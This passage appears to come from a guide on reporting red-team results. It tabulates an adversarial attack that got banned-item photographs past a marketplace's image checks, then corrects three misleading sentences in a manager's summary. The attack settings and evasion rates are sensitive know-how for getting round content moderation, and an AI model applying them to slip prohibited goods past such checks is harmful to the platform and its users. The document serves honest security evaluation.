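| Attack and effort | Auto-PGD on the raw score, with 100 steps, 10 random starts and automatic step sizes beginning at 16. Doubling the steps added no evasions. Square Attack with 5,000 queries per image found 12 that Auto-PGD had missed because its search got stuck. Auto-PGD with 50 starts found no more among the other 38. Two people worked for three weeks. |
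| Success criterion | The score is below the threshold, and at least two of three reviewers still recognise the banned item. |
| Results on the copy | Caught before the attack: 950 of 1,000. Auto-PGD evaded the classifier on 900 of these (94.7%). Both attacks together evaded it on 912 (96.0%, interval 94.8% to 97.2%). Robust accuracy is at most 3.8% on this set. |
| Results on the live site | Of the 900 Auto-PGD photographs, 720 passed the classifier and 360 passed both checks (40%, interval 36.8% to 43.2%). |
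| Baselines, all run by us on the same 950 images | Random noise, with every pixel value moved 8 steps up or down and one try per image: 19 evasions (2%). An older attack, with the same computing budget and tuning trials as Auto-PGD: 855 (90%). |
| False positives | Of 100,000 permitted listings, the two live checks together flagged 130 before the repair and 150 after it. |
| Not tested | Human review, rate limits, account bans, new photographs of the same item, and sellers without access to the model. |
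| Repair and retest | We retrained the second check (version 2.1, 6 November). It stops 342 of the 360 photographs that had passed. We then made new photographs of the same 900 items to fool both checks, and 270 passed (30%, interval 27% to 33%). |
| Conclusion | The results refute both claims, and the repair does not rescue claim B. They do not show how many sellers will use such an attack. |
| Withheld | Attack code and altered photographs. An outside laboratory reran Auto-PGD on 100 of the 950 images and evaded the copy on 93. |

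The row for untested parts is easy to leave out because it has no results. Here, the marketplace's managers can learn from it that human review might stop some of the 270 photographs, but that nobody has checked whether it does.

### The same test with three faults

A manager might shorten the entry to this:

> In October 2026 our red team attacked the site's image checks. Before our repair, four in ten banned listings could get past both checks. The team's gradient attack is 35 points stronger than the older one, which succeeds 60% of the time. We have since retrained the second check, and it now stops 95% of attacks.

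Every number in the summary has a real source, but three of its sentences are wrong.

"Four in ten banned listings" is wrong because the figure covers only altered photographs that had already fooled the copy of the classifier. Only about 5% of ordinary banned listings get through. A correct sentence would be: "Of 900 altered photographs that fooled our copy of the classifier, 360 passed both checks on the live site."

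The 60% comes from the older attack's paper, which used another classifier and a stricter limit on changes. The summary should use the baseline the team ran: "On the same 950 images, our gradient attack succeeded on 900 and the older one on 855, a difference of 4.7 percentage points."

The team measured the 95% on old photographs, which were not designed to fool the retrained check. The corrected sentence is: "The retrained check stops 95% of the photographs that used to pass, but 30% of new photographs made to fool both checks still get through." It would also be wrong to say that the repair cut the attack's success rate from 40% to 30%, because the team made the first set of photographs to fool the classifier alone. To measure the repair's effect, the team would have to run the new attack against version 2.0 as well.
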